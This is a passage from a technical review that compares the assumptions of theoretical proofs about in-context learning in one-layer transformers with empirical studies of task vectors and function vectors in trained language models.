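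The accompanying error bound has two terms. The first is n^(−1/3) up to logarithmic factors, where n is the prompt length, whatever the dimension of the tasks, so halving it takes eight times as many demonstrations. The second is (n²/Γ)^(2/(q+2)), where Γ is the number of training prompts and q grows with the dimensions of the task family and the inputs. If q is 8, halving this term takes 32 times as many training prompts. A more complicated task family therefore mainly increases the number of training prompts needed.

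The bound applies to the transformer with the lowest training loss in its class, and the proof constructs suitable weights by hand. It is not known whether gradient descent finds such weights. Li and colleagues, and Bu and colleagues in 2024, derive their results from the training process, but for much narrower kinds of new task.

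## Simplifications in the architecture and the training

The three main training proofs all cover transformers with one attention layer, one head and no positional encoding (the signal that marks each token's position in the text). Their other simplifications differ.

| | Li and colleagues | Bu and colleagues, 2024 | Bu and colleagues, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt format | Word and label stacked in one vector | Word and label stacked in one vector | Separate tokens |
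| After attention | ReLU layer | ReLU layer | Normalisation, residual stream |
| Trained weights | W_Q, W_K, W_V, W_O | Word blocks of W_Q and W_K, label block of W_O | W_Q, W_K, W_V |
| Fixed weights | Signs in the final sum | Signs in the final sum, W_V, all other blocks | W_O |
| Starting weights | Scaled identity, random W_O | Scaled identity, random W_O | Random |
| Loss | Hinge | Cross-entropy with a penalty on large weights | Cross-entropy |
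| Step size | Constant | Shrinks over time | Smaller for W_V |
| Guarantee | Hinge loss | 0-1 error | 0-1 error |

Some of the papers' terms make the networks sound larger than they are. The "two-layer" transformer of the 2024 paper has one attention layer and one ReLU layer. The 2025 paper uses "MLP", the usual name for a feed-forward layer, for the value matrix W_V, which is a linear map. The only nonlinear steps in that network are softmax and normalisation.

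### One layer and one head

In a one-layer network, the fixed embeddings enter the attention directly. The dot products between inputs never change, so the proof only needs to cover how the matrices act on a known set of directions. In a deeper network, the second layer's inputs change whenever the first layer's weights change, and the first layer's gradient depends on the second layer. The two multi-layer studies mentioned earlier avoid much of this coupling by training one layer at a time.

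The restriction to one head is easier to lift. He, Pan and colleagues study several softmax heads on linear regression, as do Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*. But according to Bu and colleagues, the analysis by Chen and colleagues has no feed-forward layer, uses squared loss and starts from diagonal matrices. The proof by Yang, Huang and colleagues covers nonlinear regression but merges the query and key matrices into one.

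### The query does not attend to itself

In a language model, the last token attends to itself as well as to the tokens before it. All three proofs leave the last token out of the attention sum.

Leaving the query out of its own attention hardly matters for the two networks with stacked prompts, because the query's label slot contains zeros. In the earlier example with four demonstrations, Li and colleagues' trained layer produced a label part of 0.896q. If the query also attended to itself, it would receive about half of the attention and the label part would fall to 0.46q, but the sign, and therefore the answer, would stay the same.

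The 2025 theorem depends on leaving the query out of its own attention sum. Question-answer training gives a clean task vector because the attention-weighted average z contains no low-level feature b_k. If the query were included, z would contain ±b_k, with the same sign as the answer in every training example, and each update would push W_V towards passing b_k on. With even attention, single-meaning words and no noise, b_k · W_V b_k would start growing about 90 per cent as fast as a_k · W_V a_k. The comparable figure for demonstration prompts in the simulations was roughly 5 per cent, and it came from chance rather than from a systematic correlation like this one.

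The network might still answer many prompts correctly, since the query would contribute a b_k of the right sign. But the proof would no longer show that the network retrieves a_k alone, and the contrast between the two kinds of training data could disappear. This is probably the most fragile premise in the architecture, and none of the three papers removes it.

### Stacked prompts and prompts without order

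A stacked prompt already pairs each word with its label. The lookup networks need this pairing because one attention weight has to select the matching word and retrieve its label. In ordinary text the label is a separate token, so a single layer that matched "Japan" with an earlier "Japan" would retrieve the vector for Japan instead of the one for Tokyo. Two layers can solve this problem. The first copies information about each word into the label that follows it, and the second does the matching. Stacking the prompt assumes that the first layer's copying has already been done.

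Bu and colleagues (2025) drop the stacking, but their tasks don't require pairing words with labels, since every label contains a_k regardless of the word it follows. Without positional encoding, the attention output doesn't depend on the order of the tokens in the demonstrations.

This rules out tasks that differ only in direction. Take the prompt "Tokyo → Japan, Paris → France, Beijing →", where the correct answer is China. Its demonstrations contain the same tokens as a prompt about capitals, so the network again retrieves a_k, the direction for "capital of". Beijing is a_k + b_k, and the sum is

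h = a_k + (a_k + b_k) = 2a_k + b_k.

Beijing scores 2.12, "capital" 2.00 and China only 1.19, so the network repeats the query. To go from capital to country, the network would have to subtract most of a_k, but nothing in an unordered collection of tokens indicates that it should.

### Fixed and zeroed weights

In the 2024 paper, Bu and colleagues set most blocks of the weight matrices to zero, so attention can compare only words, and the value matrix passes only labels to the ReLU layer. This removes many terms from the gradients. But Li and colleagues train the full matrices, and the output of the large neurons still ends up depending only on the label. Both papers fix the sign with which each neuron enters the final sum, so each neuron pushes the output toward the same answer throughout training.

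Fixing W_O to the identity in the 2025 paper has larger consequences. Together with normalisation, it gives the retrieved vector a length of exactly 1. Suppose instead that the network could retrieve r·a_k for any positive r. For the query "Japan", with a single meaning and no noise, "Tokyo" would rank first only if r were between about 0.37 and 2.31. Below that range the network would repeat "Japan", and above it, it would output "capital".

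Minimising cross-entropy would give a length outside this range. With the 114-token dictionary of the simulations, the loss is lowest at r ≈ 5.5, where "capital" has a probability of 52 per cent and Tokyo 21 per cent. With only the task's own seven tokens in the dictionary, the best length is still about 2.7. This is because a longer vector raises the probability of both of the task's labels at the expense of unrelated tokens, although it raises that of "capital" even more.

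So a trainable W_O could lower the training loss but make the top-ranked answer wrong. The learned scale factors in the normalisation layers of many language models could do the same. This error can occur only because the dictionary includes a_k as a possible answer, but the proof requires the fixed length to prevent it.

### Starting weights

Starting W_Q and W_K as small multiples of the identity gives matching demonstrations more attention weight than others before training. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the patterns have length 3 and the starting factor can be at most 0.2. At 0.2, a demonstration with the query's relevant pattern starts with an attention score 0.2² · 3² = 0.36 higher than an unrelated one, which gives it 43 per cent more weight. In the 2024 simulations of Bu and colleagues, demonstrations with the query's label start with 65 per cent more weight than the others.

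The 2024 proof uses this initialization twice. First, the initialization and the symmetry of the data together keep the average weight matrices a sum of separate scalings along a_k, b_k and the irrelevant directions. Each direction then matches only itself, so the proof can track one coefficient per direction and ignore the much larger number of pairs of different directions.

The second use concerns an early stage of training, when the ReLU layer's random starting weights may make it respond to labels in the wrong direction. While it does, attending to the correct demonstrations makes the output worse, so gradient descent reduces the attention on them. The proof models this with two coupled sequences, y for the strength of the match and z for the response of the ReLU layer. z rises steadily from a negative value, and the change in y is proportional to y·z. The match therefore weakens until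 z reaches zero and strengthens afterwards. If y started at zero, it would stay there. The initial lead has to last through this stage, which is why the theorem requires very small starting weights in the ReLU layer.

In 2025, Bu and colleagues removed the premise by drawing all three trained matrices from a Gaussian distribution. With the simulation's values, the initial match of a_k with itself, (W_K a_k) · (W_Q a_k), has a typical size of 0.00005 and is as likely to be negative as positive, so attention starts out even. The match can grow because the gradient for W_K contains W_Q x_q. An update therefore moves W_K a_k towards W_Q a_k, and the match rises in proportion to the squared length of W_Q a_k, which is about 0.003. If W_K and W_Q both started at zero, they would stay there, because each one's gradient contains the other. Huang and colleagues could start at zero only because they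 merged W_K and W_Q into one matrix.

A layer that starts from ordinary random weights can thus learn to retrieve a task. This does not show whether the lookup networks could also learn without their favorable initialization, because their data and architecture are different.

### Hinge loss and cross-entropy

Li and colleagues train with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − zF), where z is the correct label and F is the model's output. The slope of this loss is constant until zF reaches 1, so all examples below that margin count equally in the gradient, which makes the growth of the weights easy to calculate.

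Cross-entropy gives each example a weight that depends on how wrong the network still is. For two classes the weight is 1/(1 + exp(zF)), which is 0.5 when the output is zero and about 0.05 when the output is 3 with the correct sign. In the 2024 paper, Bu and colleagues bound this weight from above and below and compare the updates with differential equations that they can solve.

They also get a better dependence on the target error ε. Li and colleagues need batches that grow like 1/ε², whereas the number of steps in the 2024 theorem grows only like log(1/ε), with no condition on batch size. The argument compares the weights from an actual run, with its random batches, to the average over all possible runs:

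1. After a certain number of steps, the average weights classify every prompt correctly.
2. Any weights within a distance ν of that average also do so.
3. The step size shrinks like 1/t, which limits the influence of any single batch.
4. The probability that a run strays further than ν from the average therefore falls exponentially with the number of steps.

The penalty on large weights matters here, as it makes runs with different batches drift back together.

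Like the paper's generalisation result, this result requires the prompt to contain a demonstration with the query's label, but one in 16 of the simulation's training prompts has none. The guaranteed speed is also extremely low. With the simulation's values and the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, reaching a guaranteed error of 1 per cent takes at least 4 trillion steps. The simulation ran for 100 epochs. The exponential rate describes how the bound behaves for very small errors and does not predict actual training times.

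In the 2025 network, cross-entropy cannot come close to zero at all, because normalisation limits how large the scores can get. Suppose the network retrieves a_k perfectly for the query Japan. With 114 tokens in the dictionary, Tokyo ranks first but has a probability of only 3.6 per cent. The cross-entropy is 3.3, compared with 4.7 for a uniform guess. A proof that the loss goes to zero is therefore impossible for this architecture, and the guarantee has to be about the 0-1 error. (Bu and colleagues describe their loss as including a penalty on large weights, but the printed formula has none.)

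### A smaller step for the value matrix

The 2025 proof multiplies the learning rate of W_V by a small factor q_V. Without it, the value matrix would change far too quickly for the analysis. Up to a constant, the first phase of training lasts

σ_1² · d · K / (η · q_V)

steps, where σ_1 is the standard deviation of the starting weights in W_V. With the simulation's values this is 3,000 steps. With q_V = 1 it would be 0.03 steps, so the first update would already overshoot the whole phase.

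In the first phase, the random starting weights determine the length of the attention output. Normalisation puts this length in the denominator of the gradient. While the length stays roughly constant, a_k · W_V a_k grows by an equal amount at each step. The attention score for a_k accelerates, since its growth depends on both its current size and how much W_V has learned. In the second phase, the learned component determines the length of the output. The component's updates are now inversely proportional to its size, so it grows only like the square root of the number of steps.

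The factor q_V controls which part of the network settles first. In the first phase, the attention score can grow by a factor of at most about exp(σ_1² d / q_V), so a small q_V lets attention concentrate before W_V has changed much. The theorem sets a lower limit on q_V, apparently to stop attention from saturating in this phase. The limit contains log((M − 1)/0.06), where M is roughly the number of tokens before the query. For M = 30 this is 6.2. When one token's score exceeds each of the others by that amount, the other 29 tokens together receive about 6 per cent of the attention.

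The upper limit on q_V is mistaken as printed, because it contains the logarithm of a number that the theorem's other conditions require to be below 1. This makes the limit negative, so no positive q_V can satisfy it. Inverting that number gives a sensible condition. With the simulation's other values, and if the constant C in the conditions is 1, q_V would then have to lie between about 0.01 and 0.03, but the simulation uses 0.00001. At that value, attention may settle long before the value matrix does. Training on question-answer data still succeeds, so the result doesn't seem to depend on the exact balance between the two.

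Separate step sizes have some parallel in practice, because language models usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight according to the size of its recent gradients. *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (2024), which Bu and colleagues cite, studies a simple relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The three main proofs use plain gradient descent or its mini-batch version.

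### High dimension and low noise

Random starting weights are harmless only in high dimension. At the start, W_V sends a_k in a random direction, whose cosine with any given dictionary vector is of order 1/√d, or about 0.02 in 3,000 dimensions. The untrained attention output therefore favours no particular answer. The 2025 theorem requires d to be at least

C · M² · log(K′² N² M² / δ),

where K′ is the number of filler tokens, N the number of training examples, δ the permitted probability of failure and C a sufficiently large constant. The factor M² probably reflects dilution. Under even attention the task token contributes only 1/M of the average, and this contribution has to stand out from random effects of order 1/√d.

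In both papers, Bu and colleagues ran their simulations outside these conditions. The table uses δ = 0.1 and C = 1, which is the least strict reading of the conditions because a larger C makes every limit stricter.

| Quantity | Limit in the theorem | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dimension (2025) | At least 26,000 | 3,000 |
| Step factor q_V (2025, corrected) | At least 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Noise per coordinate (2024) | At most 0.0001 | 0.01 |
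| Starting weights of the ReLU layer (2024) | At most 0.00006 | 0.01 |

The 2024 noise limit is especially strict. The features in that simulation have length 10, and the noise vector would have to be shorter than about 0.003 to meet the limit. The noise in the simulation is a hundred times longer than that, and the network still learns. So the simulations don't test the theorems under the conditions they require, but they suggest that the mechanisms work far more widely. Conditions this strict tend to arise when a proof uses worst-case bounds on every random quantity at once.

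Li and colleagues do not need high dimension or weak interference. In their experiments, the 30 patterns span a 30-dimensional space. This works because the interference always comes from the same few directions, so training can teach the layer to ignore each of them. Gaussian noise points in a new direction every time, so a network cannot learn to filter it out, and proofs that include it must assume it is small.

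## Task vectors in trained models compared with the proofs

The three papers that introduced task vectors in 2023 studied language models that were already trained. Later studies trained small transformers from scratch to see when these vectors form. Contrary to the proofs, training on demonstration prompts produced task vectors in these later studies.

### Inserting vectors into language models

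Hendel and colleagues ran their overwriting experiment on seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, using 18 tasks such as translating a word, forming its plural or naming a country's capital. Without demonstrations or an inserted vector, the models reached only 10 to 20 per cent accuracy, so most of the reported performance came from the vector.

In a harder test, the demonstrations showed one task and the inserted vector came from another. The model mostly followed the vector, even though it could still attend to the demonstrations. When the demonstrations turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from the "-ing" task, the model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, it followed the vector in 77 and 78 per cent of cases.

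Hendel and colleagues also compared the vectors with the model's output vocabulary. For the capitals task, the ten closest tokens included "capital", "cities", "Paris", "Madrid" and "London". Todd and colleagues' vector gave a similar list, starting with Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. Both lists fit the data model of Bu and colleagues, in which a clean task concept a_k has a dot product of 1 with the token "capital", 0.71 with every capital city and only 0.10 with every country. But a plain average of the labels would also resemble many capitals, so the match is weak evidence for a separate task concept.

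In the language model GPT-J, Todd and colleagues built the function vector from 10 of the 448 attention heads. These heads attend mainly to the labels of the demonstrations. The theory would lead one to expect this, since labels contain ten times as much of a_k as query words do. Without demonstrations, adding the vector raised accuracy from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in the largest Llama 2 model. These figures count only the queries that the model could answer with ten demonstrations. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After text such as "The word "x", means", the vector for opposites raised the share of correct opposites from 1.5 to 55.2 per cent. (*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) finds such heads more simply, by measuring how far their output on task prompts departs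 from their average output on general text.)

In the network that Bu and colleagues use for their proofs, the added task vector affects the answer only through its dot products with the vocabulary, so any other vector with the same dot products would work equally well. Todd and colleagues constructed such substitutes for function vectors, matching the original vectors' probabilities over the whole vocabulary almost exactly. With the substitutes, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 29.0 per cent for capitals and from 48.2 to 39.6 per cent for opposites. A function vector inserted a third of the way through GPT-J must therefore contain information that later layers use in some other way.

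Function vectors can sometimes be added together. Todd and colleagues wanted a model to name the capital of the last country in a list. They took the vector for "capital of the first item", added the vector for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, the model answered correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when given ten demonstrations. When the task was to translate the last item into French, the same method reached only 6 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for demonstrations.

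### Where addition works and where it fails

Merullo and colleagues found that the vector was added much closer to the output. In GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" was added at layer 19. They identified the layer by reading off the model's top-ranked word after each one.

To test this vector elsewhere, they gave the model a repeating string, "table mug free China", which contains no hint of capitals, and replaced the outputs of the last six feed-forward layers with the vector. Over 248 countries and territories, the correct capital rose from about tenth to third place on average, and it came first in 21.3 per cent of cases. A vector for capitalising words put the right answer first 53.5 per cent of the time, and one for the past tense 7.8 per cent. Subtracting the capitalising vector made words lower-case, as expected if the vector is a direction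 in activation space.

The theorem of Bu and colleagues is meant to explain these measurements, but it guarantees an error close to zero, and the measured effects are modest by comparison. In 37 per cent of the capitals cases, the vector had no real effect. In GPT-J, the procedure worked well for capitalising but only weakly for the other two tasks. Feed-forward layers add the vector in GPT2-Medium, whereas the theoretical network retrieves it through attention. Merullo and colleagues found that the models did not need many of their feed-forward layers when the prompt already contained the answer, probably because attention copies the answer.

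They then looked at six more relations to see whether the query word ranked first before the answer replaced it, as "Poland" did before "Warsaw".

| Task | Type of relation | Accuracy with one demonstration | Query word rises first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person → nationality | Many-to-one | 73.2% | No |
| Country → language | Many-to-many | 71.2% | No |
| Animal → kind of animal | Many-to-many | 30.4% | No |
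| Noun → plural | One-to-one | 51.6% | Sometimes |
| Verb → third person | One-to-one | 22.4% | Yes |
| able → unable | One-to-one | 12.0% | Yes |

The model did best on two tasks that showed no sign of the mechanism, so it must answer them another way. Adding the same vector v to every input cannot exactly represent a many-to-one relation, because if Balzac + v and Monet + v both equal French, then Balzac and Monet have the same vector.

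Adding a task vector can give the right answer even when the sum only approximates the answer's vector. In the data model, let Balzac be 0.1a + b + c and French be a + b, where c is perpendicular to both a and b and represents Balzac alone. After adding a, French scores 1.485. If c has length 1, Balzac scores 1.488, so the network repeats the name. If c has length 0.5, Balzac scores only 1.21, and the network answers French. Addition could therefore work for nationalities if the part of each name's vector that is specific to the person were small.

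Opposites are a harder case. Todd and colleagues point out that if big + v = small and small + v = big, then v must be zero. The argument still holds if the right word only has to rank first. For x + v to favour y over x, and y + v to favour x over y, two inequalities have to hold, with x̂ and ŷ standing for the vectors scaled to length 1:

(x + v) · ŷ > (x + v) · x̂ and (y + v) · x̂ > (y + v) · ŷ.

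Adding the two inequalities cancels v and leaves x · ŷ + y · x̂ > ‖x‖ + ‖y‖, which is impossible. So no task vector could make the network of Bu and colleagues give opposites in both directions. GPT-J does this about half the time with a function vector, so it must compute more than a vector sum.

Bu and colleagues support their data model with plots that project GPT2-Medium's 1,024 dimensions onto two or three. Exact addition would look exact in these plots, but so could inexact addition whose errors lie mostly in the omitted dimensions. An error in a random direction keeps only about 4 per cent of its length in a two-dimensional projection and 5 per cent in a three-dimensional one. The rankings of Merullo and colleagues are much better evidence of how accurate the addition is.

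### Small transformers trained on demonstrations

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* studies transformers trained only on demonstration prompts. In the main experiment, the task is a hidden vector w with six coordinates, and the label of an input x is w · x. The researchers trained a three-layer transformer on 76.8 million different prompts with up to 63 demonstrations. They then took the activation at a label and inserted it at a placeholder token in a prompt that contained only a query. The mean squared error was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for guessing.

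Demonstration prompts can produce task vectors, so the failure theorem's conclusion does not apply to transformers in general. Whether the theorem holds for the one-layer network and data it covers remains open. The number of prompts may matter, because fresh prompts would prevent the overfitting that probably caused the failure in the simulations of Bu and colleagues. The extra layers may also matter, because the vector usually formed in the second layer, so the third could combine it with the query.

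That last step cannot be the addition in the theorem, because a regression answer is the product w · x, and adding a fixed vector to x does not compute that product for every w. The experiment shows a task vector that depends on the demonstrations and works with new queries, but does not act by addition alone.

The task vectors also appeared only when each label directly followed its input. When a separator token came between them, like the arrow in the prompts of Hendel and colleagues, the researchers found no task vector. They suggest that language models can use the arrow's meaning, whereas in a small model trained from scratch it is only a placeholder. In models with four or more layers, the task information was spread over several layers. With eight layers, inserting the vector worked barely better than guessing, although the model still learned well from demonstrations.

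*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes the vectors as often weak and mixed with information about the query. They resemble the hybrid vectors of Bu and colleagues, which mix a task concept with features of particular items. Bu and colleagues' remedy is question-answer training, in which the attention sum contains nothing about the query item. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* adds a second loss, which takes the activation at a chosen layer from one prompt, inserts it into another that contains only a query, and penalises wrong answers. With this loss, eight-layer models did almost as well with the inserted vector as with demonstrations, unless the chosen layer was one of the first. They also performed better when the task changed partway through a prompt. Both methods make information about individual items useless for prediction, which is probably why they yield cleaner task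 vectors.

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, followed the process during training. Their inputs have 16 coordinates, and each regression task uses one of four separate groups of four coordinates. A 12-layer transformer that identifies the group needs to estimate only four numbers instead of 16. Its loss fell in stages:

1. At first, the activations for the four groups overlapped, and the model behaved like a general method for 16 coordinates.
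2. One group then separated from the rest, and the model began to use a four-coordinate method for it.
3. Later the other three separated as well, and the model reached the best possible error.

Han and colleagues replaced one group's activations with the average for another group. At the intermediate stage of training, replacements among the three overlapping groups did little harm, but replacements between those groups and the separate group raised the loss sharply. At the end of training, replacements between any two groups raised the loss sharply. The model had learned to represent the groups at the same time as it learned to use those representations.

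The proof of Bu and colleagues can describe only the first of these abilities. In their network, the residual stream and fixed output matrix add the task vector to the query from the start, so the network only has to learn which vector to retrieve. In the experiment, later layers also had to learn how to use the vector.

Separate task vectors did not always form. Groups that shared coordinates stayed partly mixed after training. In a mixture of ordinary, sparse and slightly nonlinear regression, the model learned all three tasks, but their activations overlapped heavily. Removing attention heads one at a time showed that the tasks relied on the same heads. A model apparently needs to separate tasks only when they require different calculations. The data model in the proofs rules out such overlap because its task concepts are perpendicular.

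Han and colleagues scored how well language models separate tasks by measuring how often an activation's ten nearest neighbours belonged to the same task. In Llama-3.1-8B, tasks with better-separated activations tended to have higher accuracy, and separation and accuracy rose together over the training of OLMo-7B. However, high separation did not guarantee high accuracy. On tasks that ask for the first noun, verb or other part of speech in a sentence, better prompts raised the separation score from 0.68 to 0.97 but accuracy only from 25.5 to 34.4 per cent. Fine-tuning the first ten layers produced a similar score, 0.95, but an accuracy of 69.4 per cent.

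### The task vector as a combined demonstration

Dong and colleagues propose that a task vector is a weighted combination of the demonstrations and acts as one extra demonstration. They derive this for linear attention with labels y_i = W x_i, where the matrix W is the task. Each demonstration consists of an input, an empty token in place of the arrow, and a label. At the critical points they find, the first layer merges each x_i with its y_i and fills the arrow tokens with sums over all the demonstrations. Apart from scale factors, these are

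x̄ = β_1 x_1 + … + β_n x_n and ȳ = β_1 y_1 + … + β_n y_n.

Because the task is linear, ȳ = W x̄, so the combination is itself a correct demonstration. If an experimenter inserts it into a prompt with the query x_q, a layer that performs one step of gradient descent predicts a multiple of

ȳ (x̄ · x_q).

In these linear models, the arrow tokens do not improve the predictions. Dong and colleagues argue that they become useful when training randomly deletes tokens, because the combined vectors preserve information from the deleted demonstrations.

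The matrix ȳx̄ᵀ has rank one, so it maps every query to a multiple of ȳ. Dong and colleagues conclude that one task vector cannot swap two words. If such a matrix maps x to y and y to x, both are multiples of ȳ, and the swap is possible only if x = y or x = −y. They tested this prediction on Llama-7B by mixing each task with its reverse, as in "a → A, B → b", and the table gives the accuracies.

| Pair | Task vector, one direction | Task vector, reverse direction | Demonstrations, both mixed | Task vector, both mixed |
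| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lower case, upper case | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present tense, "-ing" form | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular, plural | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English, Spanish | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Opposites | | | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Copying | | | 1.00 | 0.98 |

For letters, the demonstrations gave perfect accuracy. The task vector usually led to the right letter, but about half the time it was in the wrong case.

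The rank-one argument explains this less well than it seems to, because it rules out too much. A map that sends every query to a multiple of ȳ cannot send France to Paris and Japan to Tokyo either, and task vectors manage many such tasks. The language model must be adding something, and the obvious candidate is the query itself, through the residual stream. But once the query is included, a rank-one matrix can exchange words. Let a letter be ℓ − u/2 in lower case and ℓ + u/2 in upper case, with ℓ perpendicular to u. Then the map

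x → x − 2u (u · x)/‖u‖²

swaps the two cases for every letter.

The weights β_i explain the failure better. Building the swap from demonstrations requires opposite weights for "a → A" and "B → b", but the weights in the linear analysis depend only on position. A sum with similar positive weights mixes both directions, so the difference between inputs and labels cancels.

The vector-addition account also predicts failure on letters, since adding a fixed vector cannot both capitalize lowercase letters and lowercase capitals. Opposites separate the two accounts better, because addition cannot produce them, while the rank-one account allows them if opposites have vectors x and −x. Dong and colleagues explain the 0.73 this way. Language models may instead have learned a general operation for opposites, which the vector triggers, while an operation that swaps upper and lower case is less useful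 to them. Todd and colleagues see function vectors as triggers of this kind.

Other tests partly support the combination account. In Llama-7B, information flowed from the labels to the final arrow just before the layer where inserting a vector works best. Changing a late demonstration altered the vector more than changing an early one, in line with the predicted weights. Dong and colleagues also inserted a different vector at each arrow in a prompt with several demonstrations. On Llama-13B with four demonstrations, this raised average accuracy from 84.7 to 85.6 per cent and accuracy on mixed pairs from 70.4 to 72.5 per cent.

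If a task vector acts as a demonstration, it is often much more effective than a single real one. Llama-13B scored 85.2 per cent on linguistic tasks with a task vector and 56.2 per cent with one demonstration. On factual knowledge tasks, the scores were nearly equal, at 68.8 per cent with the vector and 69.5 per cent with the demonstration.

### How to tell the two accounts apart

The two accounts use different terms but partly agree. In the network of Bu and colleagues, attention also forms a weighted sum of the demonstrations. The value matrix then removes the low-level features and keeps the task concept a_k. If the demonstrations are evenly balanced, the average word is 0.1 a_k and the average label is a_k, so there are no low-level features to remove. The formula of Dong and colleagues then gives a multiple of a_k for any query from the task. Rescaling this vector to length 1 and adding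 it to the query is exactly the calculation in the theorem.

Unbalanced demonstrations lead to different predictions. Suppose that three demonstrations have the low-level feature b_k and one has −b_k. The task-concept account still predicts a_k. The combination account gives x̄ = 0.1 a_k + 0.5 b_k and ȳ = a_k + 0.5 b_k. For the query Japan, which is 0.1 a_k − b_k, its prediction is

−0.49 (a_k + 0.5 b_k),

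which points away from the answer. For China it points towards the answer.

An experiment on a language model could extract a "capital of" vector from demonstrations with only European countries and test it on Asian ones. The vector should work about equally well for both if it contains only the task concept, but better for queries that resemble the original inputs if it is a weighted combination of the demonstrations. A second test would replace one demonstration with another from the same task, which should change a weighted combination but barely change a pure task concept. Hendel and colleagues found that vectors from different demonstrations of the same task are closer to one another than to vectors from other tasks. This fits both accounts, since item-specific parts shrink when a prompt has many demonstrations.

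### Mixtures of known tasks and directions for new ones

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, define the task vector as an average. For each training task k, they take the mean activation on long sequences from the task and subtract the mean over all tasks. The result is θ_k. They then test whether an activation h has the form

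h ≈ overall mean + Σ_k w_k θ_k + vector for the current token,

with non-negative weights w_k that sum to 1.

Yan and colleagues trained small transformers, each with at least six layers, to predict rolls of biased dice, regression labels, or sequences in which each token depends only on the previous one (Markov chains). With three training tasks, the formula fitted well in most layers, and the weights closely followed the Bayesian probability of each task given the sequence so far. Bu and colleagues also suggested interpreting the weights in their one-layer network as these probabilities, but simple examples contradict that interpretation there. Changing the weights in Yan and colleagues' transformers changed the predictions as expected. For Markov chains, it reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction and the target from 0.23 to 0.06.

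The representation did not always remain a sum of a task part and a token part up to the output. For Markov chains, the share of the explained variation that depended on particular combinations of task and token was under 1 per cent in the first two layers but 51 per cent in the last. The next token in these chains depends jointly on the task and the current token, so later layers have to convert the sum into an answer. This step is unnecessary in Bu and colleagues' data model, where the answer is already located at the sum.

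Yan and colleagues trained models on three common tasks and a varying number of rare ones. When there were many rare tasks, the models could also solve tasks absent from training, and the activations for these new tasks were nearly perpendicular to all the common task vectors. Suppressing the common-task directions and the new-task directions separately showed that they have different functions. In the table, 100 per cent means that the model lost all the benefit of the context, and higher values mean that it did worse than without context.

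| Data | Task-vector directions: loss on common tasks | Task-vector directions: loss on new tasks | Other directions: loss on common tasks | Other directions: loss on new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |

In the generalisation theorem of Bu and colleagues, new task concepts are sums of old ones, so they lie in the span of the old directions. The small transformers used other directions for new tasks, which encoded running statistics of the context, such as how often each face of the die had come up. The theorem therefore describes recombination of known tasks, and general learning of new tasks seems to need a mechanism that its network lacks.

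Some data may not produce task vectors. Yan and colleagues hid long strings of matching brackets among random tokens. Predicting the next bracket requires remembering the whole earlier string. Even in a well-trained model, the task and the last few brackets together explained less than half of the variation in the activations at some positions.

The study also covers 12 language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On familiar word tasks, activations moved towards the task's vector as the number of demonstrations grew, but on unnatural variants they stayed nearly perpendicular to the known task vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the weight on a persona described in the prompt rose from one third to 0.95 after 128 statements. Yan and colleagues observed these activations without altering them, so the causal evidence comes from the small transformers.

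### Is one vector enough?

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports a result that conflicts with the 2023 experiments. In four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, replacing the activation at one position in one layer never switched the task, at any layer, although a simple classifier could identify the task from the activations at the demonstrations with perfect accuracy. Replacing the activations at all the demonstration labels at once, about 30 per cent of the way through the model, switched the task in 96 per cent of cases.

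The network of Bu and colleagues would show part of this behavior. Its attention averages over the labels, so with ten demonstrations, changing one label leaves nine that still indicate the old task, while changing all ten changes the task. But in that network, all the information about the task then passes through one vector at the final position, so replacing this vector would also switch the task. In the four language models, no single position had this role.

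By contrast, Hendel and colleagues switched tasks with a single vector, even when the prompt contained demonstrations of another task. They used different models and prompts, and the disagreement remains unexplained. The answer format may be a factor. Replacing all the labels worked only when both tasks had compatible output formats, so part of what it transferred may have been the format rather than the rule.

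Accuracy also depends on how the vector is extracted. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) compares a model's next-token probabilities when it uses a task vector with those when it uses demonstrations. A method based on this comparison raised average accuracy by 9.2 per cent over earlier task vectors, across eight classification benchmarks and five language models. So if an experiment with one extraction method fails, a better vector may still exist.
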